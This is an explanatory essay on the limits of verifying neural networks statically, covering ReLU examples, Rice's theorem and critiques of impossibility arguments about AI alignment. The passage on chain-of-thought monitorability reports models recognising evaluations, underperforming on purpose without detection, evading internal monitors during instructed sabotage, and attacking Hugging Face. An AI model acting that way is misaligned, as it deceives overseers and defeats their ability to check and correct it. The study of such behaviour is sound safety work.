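# Whether static analysis can verify what a learned neural network computes

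## What does it mean to verify a neural network by inspecting it?

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove statements about what a trained network will do. A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by repeated multiplication and addition, with a few simple non-linear steps in between. An automatic training procedure adjusts the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, until the outputs fit a large body of examples. The weights describe the network completely, so anyone who has them can compute the output for any input. It is much less clear whether they can also prove, without trying the inputs one by one, that a certain kind of output will never occur.

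Bollig (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that a network follows a precise sequence of instructions, just as a program does, so in principle the methods for proving programs correct also apply to networks.

### A network as arithmetic

Bollig gives an example small enough to write out in full. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and its first layer computes three intermediate values, or hidden units:

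h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂)
h₃ = max(0, −x₂)

The second layer combines them into the output:

y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

The function max(0, z), called ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network that consists only of weighted sums and this function is a ReLU network. For the input (3, 2), the hidden units are 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 3. The output is always the larger of the two inputs, because h₂ − h₃ equals x₂ whatever the sign of x₂, and h₁ adds the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds x₂. This argument covers every pair of real numbers and does not require running the network.

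A second network in the notes has the same shape and less friendly weights:

h₁ = max(0, 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)
h₂ = max(0, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)
h₃ = max(0, 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)
y = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

Its output is 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Each is close to the larger input, and algebra shows that the errors, which might look like noise from these runs alone, follow a formula. When both inputs are positive and x₂ is the larger, h₃ is zero and the network reduces to y = 0.9972x₂ − 0.0048x₁ + 0.07, so for large inputs the output falls further below x₂ as the inputs grow. For (−5, −5), all three hidden units are zero and the output is 0.07, although the larger number is −5. Three units can be on or off in at most eight combinations, few enough to work through by hand.

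### From one token to an agent

A language model is a much bigger function, and almost all current ones use a design called the transformer. Raschka, who writes about model architecture, describes the steps. A program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feedforward step, a small network similar to the two above, transforms each list separately. After the last block, an output layer assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

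A forward pass is one such evaluation, from input to probabilities. It takes a fixed number of operations for an input of a given length. Some recent designs, called looped transformers, run the same blocks more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model with public weights, runs its 22 blocks twice. Other designs let the number of rounds vary from token to token, but only up to a maximum, so the work in a forward pass is still bounded.

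A forward pass gives probabilities for only the next token. To produce a sentence, an ordinary program called the generation loop picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Reasoning models use the loop to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can then wrap the loop in another program, a harness, which treats some of the output as commands (click here, run this code), executes them and feeds the results back as input. With tools like these, and with notes that persist from one session to the next, the system becomes an agent.

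"Verifying the model" can mean several things. One is proving that, in a single forward pass, no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens gives a certain unwanted token a probability above one in a thousand. This claim concerns a bounded calculation, and it establishes little about the generation loop, because small probabilities add up over many steps. A token with a probability of one in a thousand at every step has about a 63% chance of appearing in a text of 1,000 tokens. Claims about the loop, such as that the system never prints a given password or that it always stops, concern whole texts, whose length nobody knows in advance.

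Much of what determines an agent's behavior lies outside the network's weights. For example, the harness alone might guarantee that the agent never deletes a file outside its working folder, by refusing any command that would do so. An agent with a flawless network could still fail if the harness parses the network's output incorrectly. Bollig adds that specifications for a network that controls something usually involve time as well as arithmetic. For example, a specification might require that whenever a quantity reaches a critical threshold, it soon drops below it again.

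### The terms of the problem

Static analysis means drawing conclusions about a program or network from its code or weights, without running it on particular inputs. The algebra above is an example. Dynamic analysis means drawing conclusions from runs on chosen inputs, such as feeding in (4, 93) and observing an output of 92.79. Recording the hidden units during a run is still dynamic analysis, and much of what people describe as looking inside a model consists of such recordings.

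A semantic property, such as "the output is never smaller than either input", depends only on which outputs a system gives for which inputs. A structural property, such as having three hidden units or containing no loop, belongs to the system's description. The two small networks have the same structure but compute different functions. Conversely, doubling the weights that lead into h₁ and halving the weight that leads out of it changes the file but leaves every output the same. Structural properties are easy to check, but most questions about safety are semantic.

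Verifying a network requires a specification, a precise statement of the property to be proved. Bollig lists several properties that people can specify. A loan network is fair if two applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity always get the same decision. An image classifier is robust if small changes to a picture do not change its label. A small network is equivalent to a large one on a set of inputs if the two always choose the same class for those inputs, and the small one can then safely replace the large one there. But nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and such a definition would probably make the network unnecessary. "Honest" and "harmless" seem at least as hard to define as "dog", which limits what can be verified, however good the verifiers become.

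A verifier is sound if it never certifies a system that violates the specification, and complete if it certifies every system that meets it. Suppose the specification for the exact network, which computes the larger of its two inputs, is that the output stays below 15 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 10. The network meets this specification, since its output cannot exceed 10. A crude verifier might bound each hidden unit separately, with h₁ at most 10, h₂ at most 10, and h₃ at least 0, and conclude that y is at most 20. These bounds are correct, so a verifier that relies on them never certifies a network that violates the specification, which makes it sound. But it is incomplete, because a bound of 20 is too loose to certify this network. Bounding the units separately leaves out the fact that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 10 at once.

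A checker that runs the network on the four corner cases (0, 0), (0, 10), (10, 0) and (10, 10) and certifies it if all four outputs are below 15 is complete, because it never rejects a network that meets the specification. It is not sound, because a network's output can be below 15 at the corners but not between them. Any test suite that issues a certificate when it finds no failure is likewise complete but not sound, unless it covers every possible input. Even for a network with two 32-bit inputs, that means testing about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, which would take about 585 years at a billion runs per second.

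### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a tester draws a million inputs at random from the same source as the real inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^1,000,000, which is about 5% when p = 0.000003. The tester can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, failure rates above roughly 3 in a million, but not lower ones. That is a strong result for many purposes, but a service that handles a billion requests could still have about 3,000 failures.

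The calculation also depends heavily on the inputs coming "from the same source". For inputs between 0 and 10, the second small network's output is always within 1 of the larger number, so a tester who allows that margin would find no errors in a million runs. At (−5, −5), the output is off by more than 5. More runs between 0 and 10 would never reveal this error, but the algebra does because it also covers negative numbers.

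A language model's test results may also fail to predict its behaviour in use because the model may behave differently when the input looks like a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September 2026, includes an evaluation by the outside group Apollo. At the highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of the samples contained remarks in the chain of thought about being under evaluation. Given this and the short time it had, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Six days after publication, OpenAI clarified in the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

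A proof holds for every input in the set that the specification names, regardless of where the input comes from. But it covers only the specified property, whereas a tester who reads the outputs may find a fault that nobody had in mind.

### Why look inside at all?

Besides tests and proofs, developers have had a third source of evidence in the model's chain of thought. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading it was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

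This evidence now seems to be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's monitorability, meaning how far a monitor can detect misbehaviour, is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. In adversarial tests, the model could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage. Reasoning text is also weaker evidence when a model can easily shape it on request, and Astra follows instructions about the form of its reasoning far more often than Sol does. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI measured a success rate of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol.

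These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol, so I would not read them as a sign that Astra is the more dangerous model. They do affect how anyone would find out whether a model is dangerous, and OpenAI concludes that it is important to develop auditing techniques beyond the chain of thought. By November OpenAI had released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi in *AI #195*, an issue of a newsletter on AI. Astra is also not the only case, since researchers at Anthropic, a rival developer, found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, as Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

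Some of the alarm in September concerned looped transformers, which Kahn describes as doing part of their reasoning without writing it to the scratch pad. Raschka notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed that Astra loops, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the model's increased control over its chain of thought. The difficulty exists even without looping, because every forward pass is a calculation that produces only one token of text. The more a model can do within a forward pass, the less of its reasoning there is to read.

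*The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, sets out the best-known version of the hope that a network can be verified by inspecting it. The essay argues for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a trained network carries out. The long-run aim is a "brain scan" for models, a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Amodei bet strongly that this would arrive within 5 to 10 years, and set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". The evidence behind this optimism was largely dynamic, meaning that it came from running models. Researchers had recorded a model's internal activity and found millions of patterns that match recognisable concepts, and had traced how "Dallas" leads to "Texas"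 and then to "Austin" when the question is about a state capital.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, but over the past year has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons are practical, such as the loss of monitorability and the need to investigate actual incidents.

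A more drastic objection, from theory, is that large neural networks are capable of universal computation, so Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding how they behave, and no amount of work on their internals can guarantee a complete account of what they will do. If this is right, better tools will not make the full version of the brain scan possible. But the objection only rules out certainty about all problems, whereas Amodei asked for a high probability of catching most of them, and a diagnostic can be useful without being certain. Where a single rare failure would be a catastrophe, catching most problems may not be enough, and then it matters a great deal whether the theorem applies. That depends in part on whether the thing being inspected is a forward pass, which can do only limited computation, or a loop that can keep running.

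## What does Rice's theorem rule out, and what does it leave possible?

Rice's theorem establishes that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation and published it in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) in the form "no nontrivial class is completely recursive", where "completely recursive" means, roughly, that an algorithm can decide what belongs to the class.

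A program here may use unlimited memory and run forever. Two programs behave alike if, on every input, they either give the same answer or both run forever. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. The theorem covers programs in every Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation a computer could carry out with unlimited memory and time.

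### The proof

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. Suppose there were such an algorithm, H. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when its input is its own text. D loops forever if H predicts that the program stops, and stops if H predicts that it loops. When D receives its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and no such algorithm can exist.

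Now suppose that a checker C decides some non-trivial semantic property P. Let Loop be a program that runs forever on every input, and assume that Loop lacks P. (If Loop has P, the same argument works for the opposite property, which C also decides once its answers are swapped.) At least one program has P; call it Q. To find out whether a program A stops on an input I, write a new program T that does the following with any input y:

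1. Run A on I and discard the result.
2. Run Q on y and return its answer.

If A stops on I, T gives the same answers as Q, only later, so T has P. If A never stops on I, T never reaches step 2, so it behaves like Loop and lacks P. We could therefore use C to find out whether A stops on I by checking whether T has P. This doesn't require running T, and writing T only requires copying A, I and Q into a short text. C would solve the halting problem, so C cannot exist either.

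For example, let P be "prints the password on some input", and let Q be a program that prints it. Let A search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. T prints the password only if such a number exists. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is that there is none. To decide whether T has property P by reading it, C would have to settle the conjecture.

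The proof needs P to be semantic because it relies on C giving T and Q the same verdict when they behave alike. It shows only that every checker fails on some program, which can differ between checkers. No single program makes every checker fail, because either the checker that always answers yes or the one that always answers no is right about it, but the difficulty is knowing which one.

### Dropping one condition at a time

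The theorem applies to a checker that takes any program as input, always finishes with a correct yes or no, and judges the program's behaviour rather than its text. Useful checkers are possible if any one of these conditions is dropped.

A checker that may answer "unknown" can be sound and still certify many programs. Rice's theorem implies that it must sometimes answer "unknown" or fail to finish. But no single program has to remain undecided, because a developer who finds a proof for that program can add the case to the checker.

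A checker that is allowed to run forever can also detect every program that violates "never prints the password". It runs the program for one step on the first input, then two steps on each of the first two inputs, then three steps on each of the first three, and so on. If any input makes the program print the password, this search eventually reaches it. If none does, the search goes on forever. Because this search can confirm every violation, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can confirm every case of compliance.

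A third possibility is to accept only some programs. In the forum discussion *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, one reply mentions Coq and Idris, programming languages whose type checkers can guarantee that a program stops, though Idris does so only where the programmer asks for it. In exchange for this guarantee, the programmer gives up the ability to write some programs.

Some properties are undecidable even for programs that always stop. For any program A and input I, we can write a second program that takes a number n, runs A on I for n steps, and outputs 1 if A has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. This second program always stops, and it outputs 0 for every n exactly when A never stops on I. So no algorithm can decide, for all programs of this kind, whether they always output 0. The difficulty arises because there are infinitely many possible inputs. If a program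 always stops and has only finitely many possible inputs, a verifier can in principle run it on each of them and compare the results with the specification.

Finally, a checker can use structural checks, which are decidable and some of which guarantee semantic properties. For example, a program without loops or recursion always stops, and a program without a print instruction never prints a password. These checks reject some harmless programs, such as one with a print instruction in a branch that never runs. A programmer can usually rewrite rejected code until it passes, but this is harder with a trained network because nobody wrote its weights.

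### One program at a time

Most people who want to verify something have a particular program to check. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by CSER, a University of Cambridge research centre that studies existential risks, gives the example of a program that can be verified because it just prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. The response compares programs with theorems: no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

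Verifying a single program therefore depends on whether a proof exists and whether anyone can find it. CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. That seems too reassuring, because the Goldbach search above is only a few lines long. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) describes even smaller cases, the "busy beavers", which are a kind of Turing machine. Turing machines are very simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Among all Turing machines that have the same number of internal states and start on a blank tape, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before it stops.

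The champion among machines with five states and two symbols dates from 1989. Its table has only ten rules, yet it writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. The record for six states already exceeds 10^18,267 symbols. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Nobody designed these machines to be difficult. They turned up in a search through all the possible tables. After decades of work on the problem, an online collaboration settled every case in 2024, with a proof that a computer checked.

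Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what such work can achieve within any fixed set of rules. A formal system is a list of axioms and rules precise enough for a program to check proofs. Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. A version for programs follows from the halting problem. Suppose that a system F proves only true statements and can prove "A never stops on I" whenever that is true. One could then decide whether A stops on I by alternating between running A on I and checking the possible proofs in F, until either the run stops or the proof turns up. That would solve the halting problem, so there must be some program A and input I for which A never stops on I but F cannot prove it.

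One such program searches F's proofs for a contradiction and stops if it finds one. If F is consistent, the program runs forever, but F cannot prove that it does. A stronger system that adds the axiom that F is consistent can prove it immediately, but relying on that proof requires a good reason to trust the added axiom.

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Gödel's theorem to argue that a static verifier working in a fixed formal system must either fail to certify some safe systems or issue false certificates. This is correct for a verifier that must handle all programs, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular AI system is among the unprovable cases. The theorem also has no bearing on claims that a finite calculation can settle. If a claim concerns one forward pass on prompts of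 up to 1,000 tokens, then a proof or a refutation exists, because someone could in principle list every prompt and compute every result. The list may be far too long to write down, so this method may be impractical even though the claim can be proved or refuted in principle.

### A language model built for the proof

The best-known arguments about AI repeat the proof of Rice's theorem with a harmful act in place of the password. *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), a blog essay by Noetic Engines, reduces alignment to the modest demand that a language model never produce a sentence advocating violence. It supposes that an oracle could tell, for any model and any prompt, whether the model will ever produce such a sentence. For any Turing machine and input, the essay then constructs a "language model" that simulates the machine, writes a harmless sentence after each step, and writes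 one advocating violence if the machine stops. The oracle's answer for this model would reveal whether the machine stops.

Alfonseca and colleagues, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe a program called HaltHarm that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and, if the machine halts, executes HarmHumans(), an instruction that by definition harms people. A procedure that could decide whether any given program harms people could decide whether HaltHarm does, and would therefore solve the halting problem.

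Both reductions are valid, but neither involves a trained model. Noetic Engines calls its construction a fairly trivial "LLM", in quotation marks, and notes that getting the same behaviour by modifying a real one would be nontrivial. The construction is a generation loop with unlimited memory, followed by a violent sentence. A sound verifier could handle both this construction and HaltHarm without solving the halting problem, by refusing to certify anything that contains such an ending. It would also reject versions that never reach the ending, but nobody needs those versions. The argument matters in practice only if a sound verifier also cannot certify the models that people want to deploy, and the reduction gives no reason to think that.

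The essay's proof shows only that no algorithm can tell, for every language model, whether it will produce a violent sentence. The essay also presents as mathematical fact that preventing such sentences is impossible, which the proof does not show. Preventing them in one model is easy if usefulness does not matter, since a model that can output only digits will never produce a violent sentence.

The essay is more careful elsewhere. It describes "hard alignment", the demand that a system never misbehave, as a straw man that most researchers do not pursue, and it describes reducing risk across a wide range of situations as profoundly worthwhile. Its main criticism is that public discussion keeps returning to the demand for perfection.

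### Systems that can run any program

A 2025 essay by Noetic Engines applies Rice's theorem to mechanistic interpretability and rules out a complete account of any network capable of universal computation. Undecidability can also arise for a single fixed program, so the usual reply that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs does not fully answer this argument. A universal machine is a single program that can run any other program it receives as input, and no algorithm can tell for every input whether it will stop, since that would solve the halting problem. So if a fixed AI system is universal, no procedure can predict for every prompt what it will eventually do.

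A statement about all prompts at once may still have an easy proof. A universal machine can run any program, and no procedure can predict in every case whether it will stop. But if its display can show only digits, it will never display a word. Universality therefore rules out a complete account of the machine's behavior, but not a proof that one particular bad outcome never happens.

The essay accepts that certainty is possible in bounded domains, though it calls these incredibly limited. It supports more funding for interpretability, aimed at tractable problems such as detecting jailbreaks, but disputes the impression that full interpretability is only a matter of engineering.

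Alfonseca and colleagues explicitly assume universality. They define a superintelligent program as one that can simulate a universal Turing machine, takes the state of the world as its input, and has at least one harmful instruction available. They conclude that nobody can compute a perfect containment strategy, which they define as one that stops the program whenever it would do harm and otherwise lets it act. The second half of this definition forbids false alarms. If false alarms are allowed, containment is possible, because a controller could block every action that it cannot prove harmless within a minute. Such a controller might block so much that the system becomes useless, but that depends on the system rather than on computability theory.

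Alfonseca and colleagues expect approximate methods to achieve, at best, an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. That is true of a controller that must decide correctly in every case. A controller that treats every doubtful case as harmful also makes errors, but it never allows a harmful case.

CSER objects to the assumption because developers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that people choose what to compute for reasons and are not unpredictable in principle. The assumption looks more plausible for today's agents than it may have in 2021, because their harnesses run whatever code the model writes. But a harness can stop that code after a minute and deny it access to files and networks, and a proof about the harness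 alone may then be enough.

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language. But some programs written in Turing-complete languages can be verified. A simple example is a program that prints one sentence and halts, which can be written in any such language. CSER notes that researchers have also verified an operating system, which is far more substantial.

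### An adversary that contains its verifier

Melo, Máximo and colleagues reach the same impossibility by a different construction in their preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), later revised and published in *Scientific Reports* as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume that a computable "judge" can tell whether a given output is acceptable for a given input, and ask whether a verifier V could decide, for every model, whether all its outputs will pass.

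Their counterexample is a model M′ that contains a copy of V and of its own code, and runs V on that code. If V outputs "aligned", M′ gives an unacceptable output on at least one input. If V outputs "misaligned", M′ gives only acceptable outputs. V is wrong in both cases. The construction is valid because a program can obtain its own code by a standard technique.

The contradiction depends on V having to answer yes or no. Suppose instead that V is sound but does not have to issue a certificate, and that M′ violates the specification if V certifies it and meets the specification otherwise. V cannot certify M′, because M′ would then violate the specification and V would not be sound. V therefore fails to certify M′ even though M′ meets the specification, but M′ meets it only because V did not certify it.

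M′ must also be able to run V to the end. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary needs a computer at least equal to the verifier's, since the adversary contains the verifier's code. A network limited to a fixed number of operations cannot finish running V if V needs more than that. The construction therefore does not rule out a verifier that uses much more computation than the network it examines. It does show that developers should not expect one program to correctly classify every program of its own size and speed.

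Melo and colleagues stress the word "arbitrary" in their result. They note that an ordinary feedforward network always halts, so a verifier could check all 2^L possible inputs of L bits, and they propose building AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. Their more general claim, that guaranteed halting also makes alignment decidable, holds only if the number of possible inputs is also finite, as the step-counting program above shows.

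### Reading the weights or asking questions

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, presents two impossibility theorems. The first combines Rice's theorem, for Turing-complete systems, with a result about the computing time needed to verify feedforward networks. The second concerns the evidence available to a verifier, which can test only a limited number of inputs in reasonable time. If an aligned system and a misaligned one behave the same on all of those inputs and differ only elsewhere, the verifier must give both the same verdict. A verifier that never certifies a misaligned system must therefore also reject the aligned one.

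This holds for a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs. But in Agarwal's definitions, the verifier receives the system itself, and the verifier's running time is measured in terms of the number of parameters in the system. A verifier that can read the parameters may give different verdicts on two systems that produce the same output on every tested input.

Agarwal's own example is a system that can be verified from its parameter. The system has one parameter, θ, and receives a number x between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned, and one with θ = 0.06 is not. The two differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who tries no input there cannot tell them apart. A verifier that can read θ only has to compare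 it with 0.05. This verifier is sound, complete and fast, a combination that the theorem rules out.

Even the tester does better than the example suggests, because the standard of 0.05 is known in advance. One run with x = 0.05 gives 1 for the aligned system and 0 for the misaligned one. This run gives the right answer for every system except the one whose θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal derives a minimum error for testers by letting an adversary choose the standard after the tester has chosen the inputs.

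Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. She applied bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, upper and lower limits on a network's values for a whole set of inputs. It certified regions of up to 49% of this square of inputs and was inconclusive on larger ones. For the full square, it could guarantee only that the output is at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as the gap that her second theorem predicts. But bound propagation uses the weights rather than testing individual inputs, so a more likely cause is that bounding each hidden unit separately gives loose limits. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may not have met the specification on the full square.

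Gumbau Mezquita reasons the same way about practical verification. He argues that no algorithm can work through infinitely many inputs, so any verifier that finishes can inspect only a bounded part of a system's behaviour, and the system can always misbehave outside that part. The algebra for the small network that computes the larger of two numbers is a counterexample, because it covers every pair of inputs without running the network.

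Both arguments are sound as warnings about testing, and they apply to an auditor who can only send prompts to a model through its developer's interface. Agarwal is also right to advise that a safety claim should state which systems, inputs and specification it covers, what kind of error it permits, and what it does not cover.

### One finite system or all of them

Rice's theorem concerns idealised machines with endless memory, but real computers are finite, so one response is to verify the actual machine instead. Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can in principle decide whether any single fixed finite system is safe, although the search may take impossibly long. But he argues that a guarantee for general AI would have to hold across all finite hardware configurations. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order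 logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists"), whether it is true in all finite structures.

A question about all finite configurations covers infinitely many cases, because there is no largest configuration. A developer who deploys one system on known hardware does not need to answer it. Someone who does need an answer may still find a proof, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out only a method that works for every statement. For example, one can prove that the machine with the digits-only display never shows a word, however much memory it has.

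Gumbau Mezquita considers all configurations because an AI system that rewrites itself may turn into any of them. He applies Rice's theorem to the property "remains safe after the next change" to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether its next modification will preserve a safety property. The proof is correct under his assumptions, but it does not imply his conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have its safety certified for good.

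A small example meets all his assumptions. In this example, a program is safe if it answers every input and never answers 0. Each modification adds 1 to every answer, unless the old version answered 1 to the input 0, in which case the new version answers 0 to every input. This rule can make a safe program unsafe, since it turns the program that always answers 1 into one that always answers 0. But if the first program always answers 2, the next version always answers 3, the one after that always answers 4, and so on. A one-line induction proves that the behaviour changes at every step and never becomes unsafe.

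His argument is stronger for unrestricted self-modification, where nobody knows in advance what the changes will be. He also describes ways around the difficulty, such as permitting only a small, fixed set of changes or requiring the system to supply a proof of safety that a fast verifier can check. These methods make the system somewhat less capable, because it must forgo safe changes and actions that are outside the permitted set or whose proofs are too complex.

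Checking whether a finite computer will stop takes only about twice that computer's memory. A computer with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, so if it has not stopped after 2^m steps without new input, it has repeated a state and will never stop. A verifier therefore needs room only for a copy of that memory and an m-bit step counter. Melo and colleagues also worry that verifying one computer would take a much larger one, and verifying that one a larger one still, which is too pessimistic about memory. But 2^m steps is far too many even when m is a few hundred, so they rightly ask for systems that an analyst can check within a feasible number of steps.

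Whether Rice's theorem applies to today's language models depends on whether they are treated as idealised machines or finite ones. Agarwal, despite her paper's title, accepts that a deployed model with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision is not Turing-complete in the strict sense the theorem requires. She claims undecidability only for transformers that researchers have shown to be Turing-complete under special conditions.

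## Is a deployed language model Turing-complete?

A Turing-complete system needs unlimited memory, so any proof that a neural network is Turing-complete must assume a source of it. Some proofs place this memory in the digits of the network's numbers, others in the text the network reads, and others in storage outside the network. A deployed language model works at fixed precision, meaning it stores every number in a set number of bits, often 16. Its context window limits how many tokens it can take into account at once. Developers set both limits before release, so only outside storage can grow while the model is in use.

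### Memory in the digits

The oldest results concern recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers from each step to the next. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that a recurrent network of fixed size with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine if its arithmetic has unlimited precision. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) notes that such constructions typically use this precision to encode data structures such as stacks.

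A version in decimal digits shows how this can work. A stack is a list that a program can change only at the top. Let 0.101 stand for a stack with 1 on top, then 0, then 1. To put another 1 on top, the network divides by 10 and adds 0.1, which gives 0.1101. To take it off, the network multiplies by 10 and subtracts 1. Weighted sums and ReLU are enough to read the top symbol, because the number is at least 0.1 when that symbol is 1 and below 0.02 when it is 0. Two stacks can hold a Turing machine's tape, one for the part left of the machine's current position and one for the rest.

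Every symbol on the tape takes up a decimal place, so a tape of a million symbols needs about a million digits. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven, so rounding would erase the rest of the tape.

*Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) proves a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks, covering semantic properties such as robustness to small changes in the input. The result depends heavily on how the paper defines a recurrent network. Its "RNN machine" has an endless row of registers, each of which can hold a whole number of any size. It can add vectors, multiply by a matrix and apply ReLU. But it also has all the instructions (set a register to zero, add 1, subtract 1, jump and halt) of an abacus machine, a simple model of a computer that is already Turing-complete.

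The proof that RNN machines are Turing-complete uses only the abacus instructions, so it would work just as well without the matrices and ReLU. The theorem therefore covers programs that may contain network operations, but it gives no information about trained networks. Dantsin and Wolpert note that algorithms may still be able to test these properties for restricted classes of networks. One such class is recurrent networks that run at fixed precision with no extra registers. If the numbers carried from step to step total b bits, the network can be in at most 2^b states.

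Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that transformers are Turing-complete. According to a survey of such results by Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, the 2019 proof assumes exact arithmetic with unlimited precision and a context window that grows by one token at every step.

### Memory in the text

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) summarises earlier results on what transformers can compute. In a single forward pass, without a chain of thought, a transformer can solve only problems that shallow circuits (networks of logic gates with few layers) can solve. With a chain of thought whose length is polynomial in the input length, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

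William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the best-known result of this type in a 2024 paper. In their construction, each token of the chain of thought records one step of a Turing machine, including the symbol the machine writes and the direction it moves. To find the symbol at the current tape position, the transformer looks back through the text for the last step that wrote there. The whole history must stay in the context window, and the bits used for each number must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

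Logarithmic growth would add only a few dozen bits over a trillion steps, but *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) argues that rounding can break these constructions at small context lengths, even with 32-bit numbers. The paper gives a construction closer to real models, in which a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. But the number of layers and their width must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each transformer works only up to a limit that its builder chooses in advance.

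They also trained small transformers to imitate a search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that wrote one long chain of thought failed beyond a certain length. Making them larger helped, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. Models of the same size that periodically replaced their working with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles. Brösamle and Eckstein caution that even if a transformer can represent a computation, training will not necessarily find it.

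Li and Wang prove that a transformer of constant bit-size, which has a fixed number of parameters at a fixed precision, is Turing-complete if its context window can grow. Their proof treats the window as a queue, in which the oldest token leaves the front as a new one joins the back. The queue holds a Turing machine's tape, with the two ends joined in a circle. At each step, the transformer reads the oldest token, computes its replacement and writes that at the back. Most steps just copy a symbol from the front to the back, until the part of the tape that needs changing comes round again.

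The window then has to be only as long as the tape, however long the computation takes. It can be much shorter than the computation, because some problems, such as Sokoban puzzles, need little memory but probably an enormous number of steps. Li and Wang also prove the converse, that a computer can simulate any such transformer using memory proportional to the length of the window. It only has to store the tokens currently in the window and recalculate the next one. A window of length s therefore gives the same computing power as a tape of length s, up to a constant factor, and a transformer whose window cannot grow has a bounded memory.

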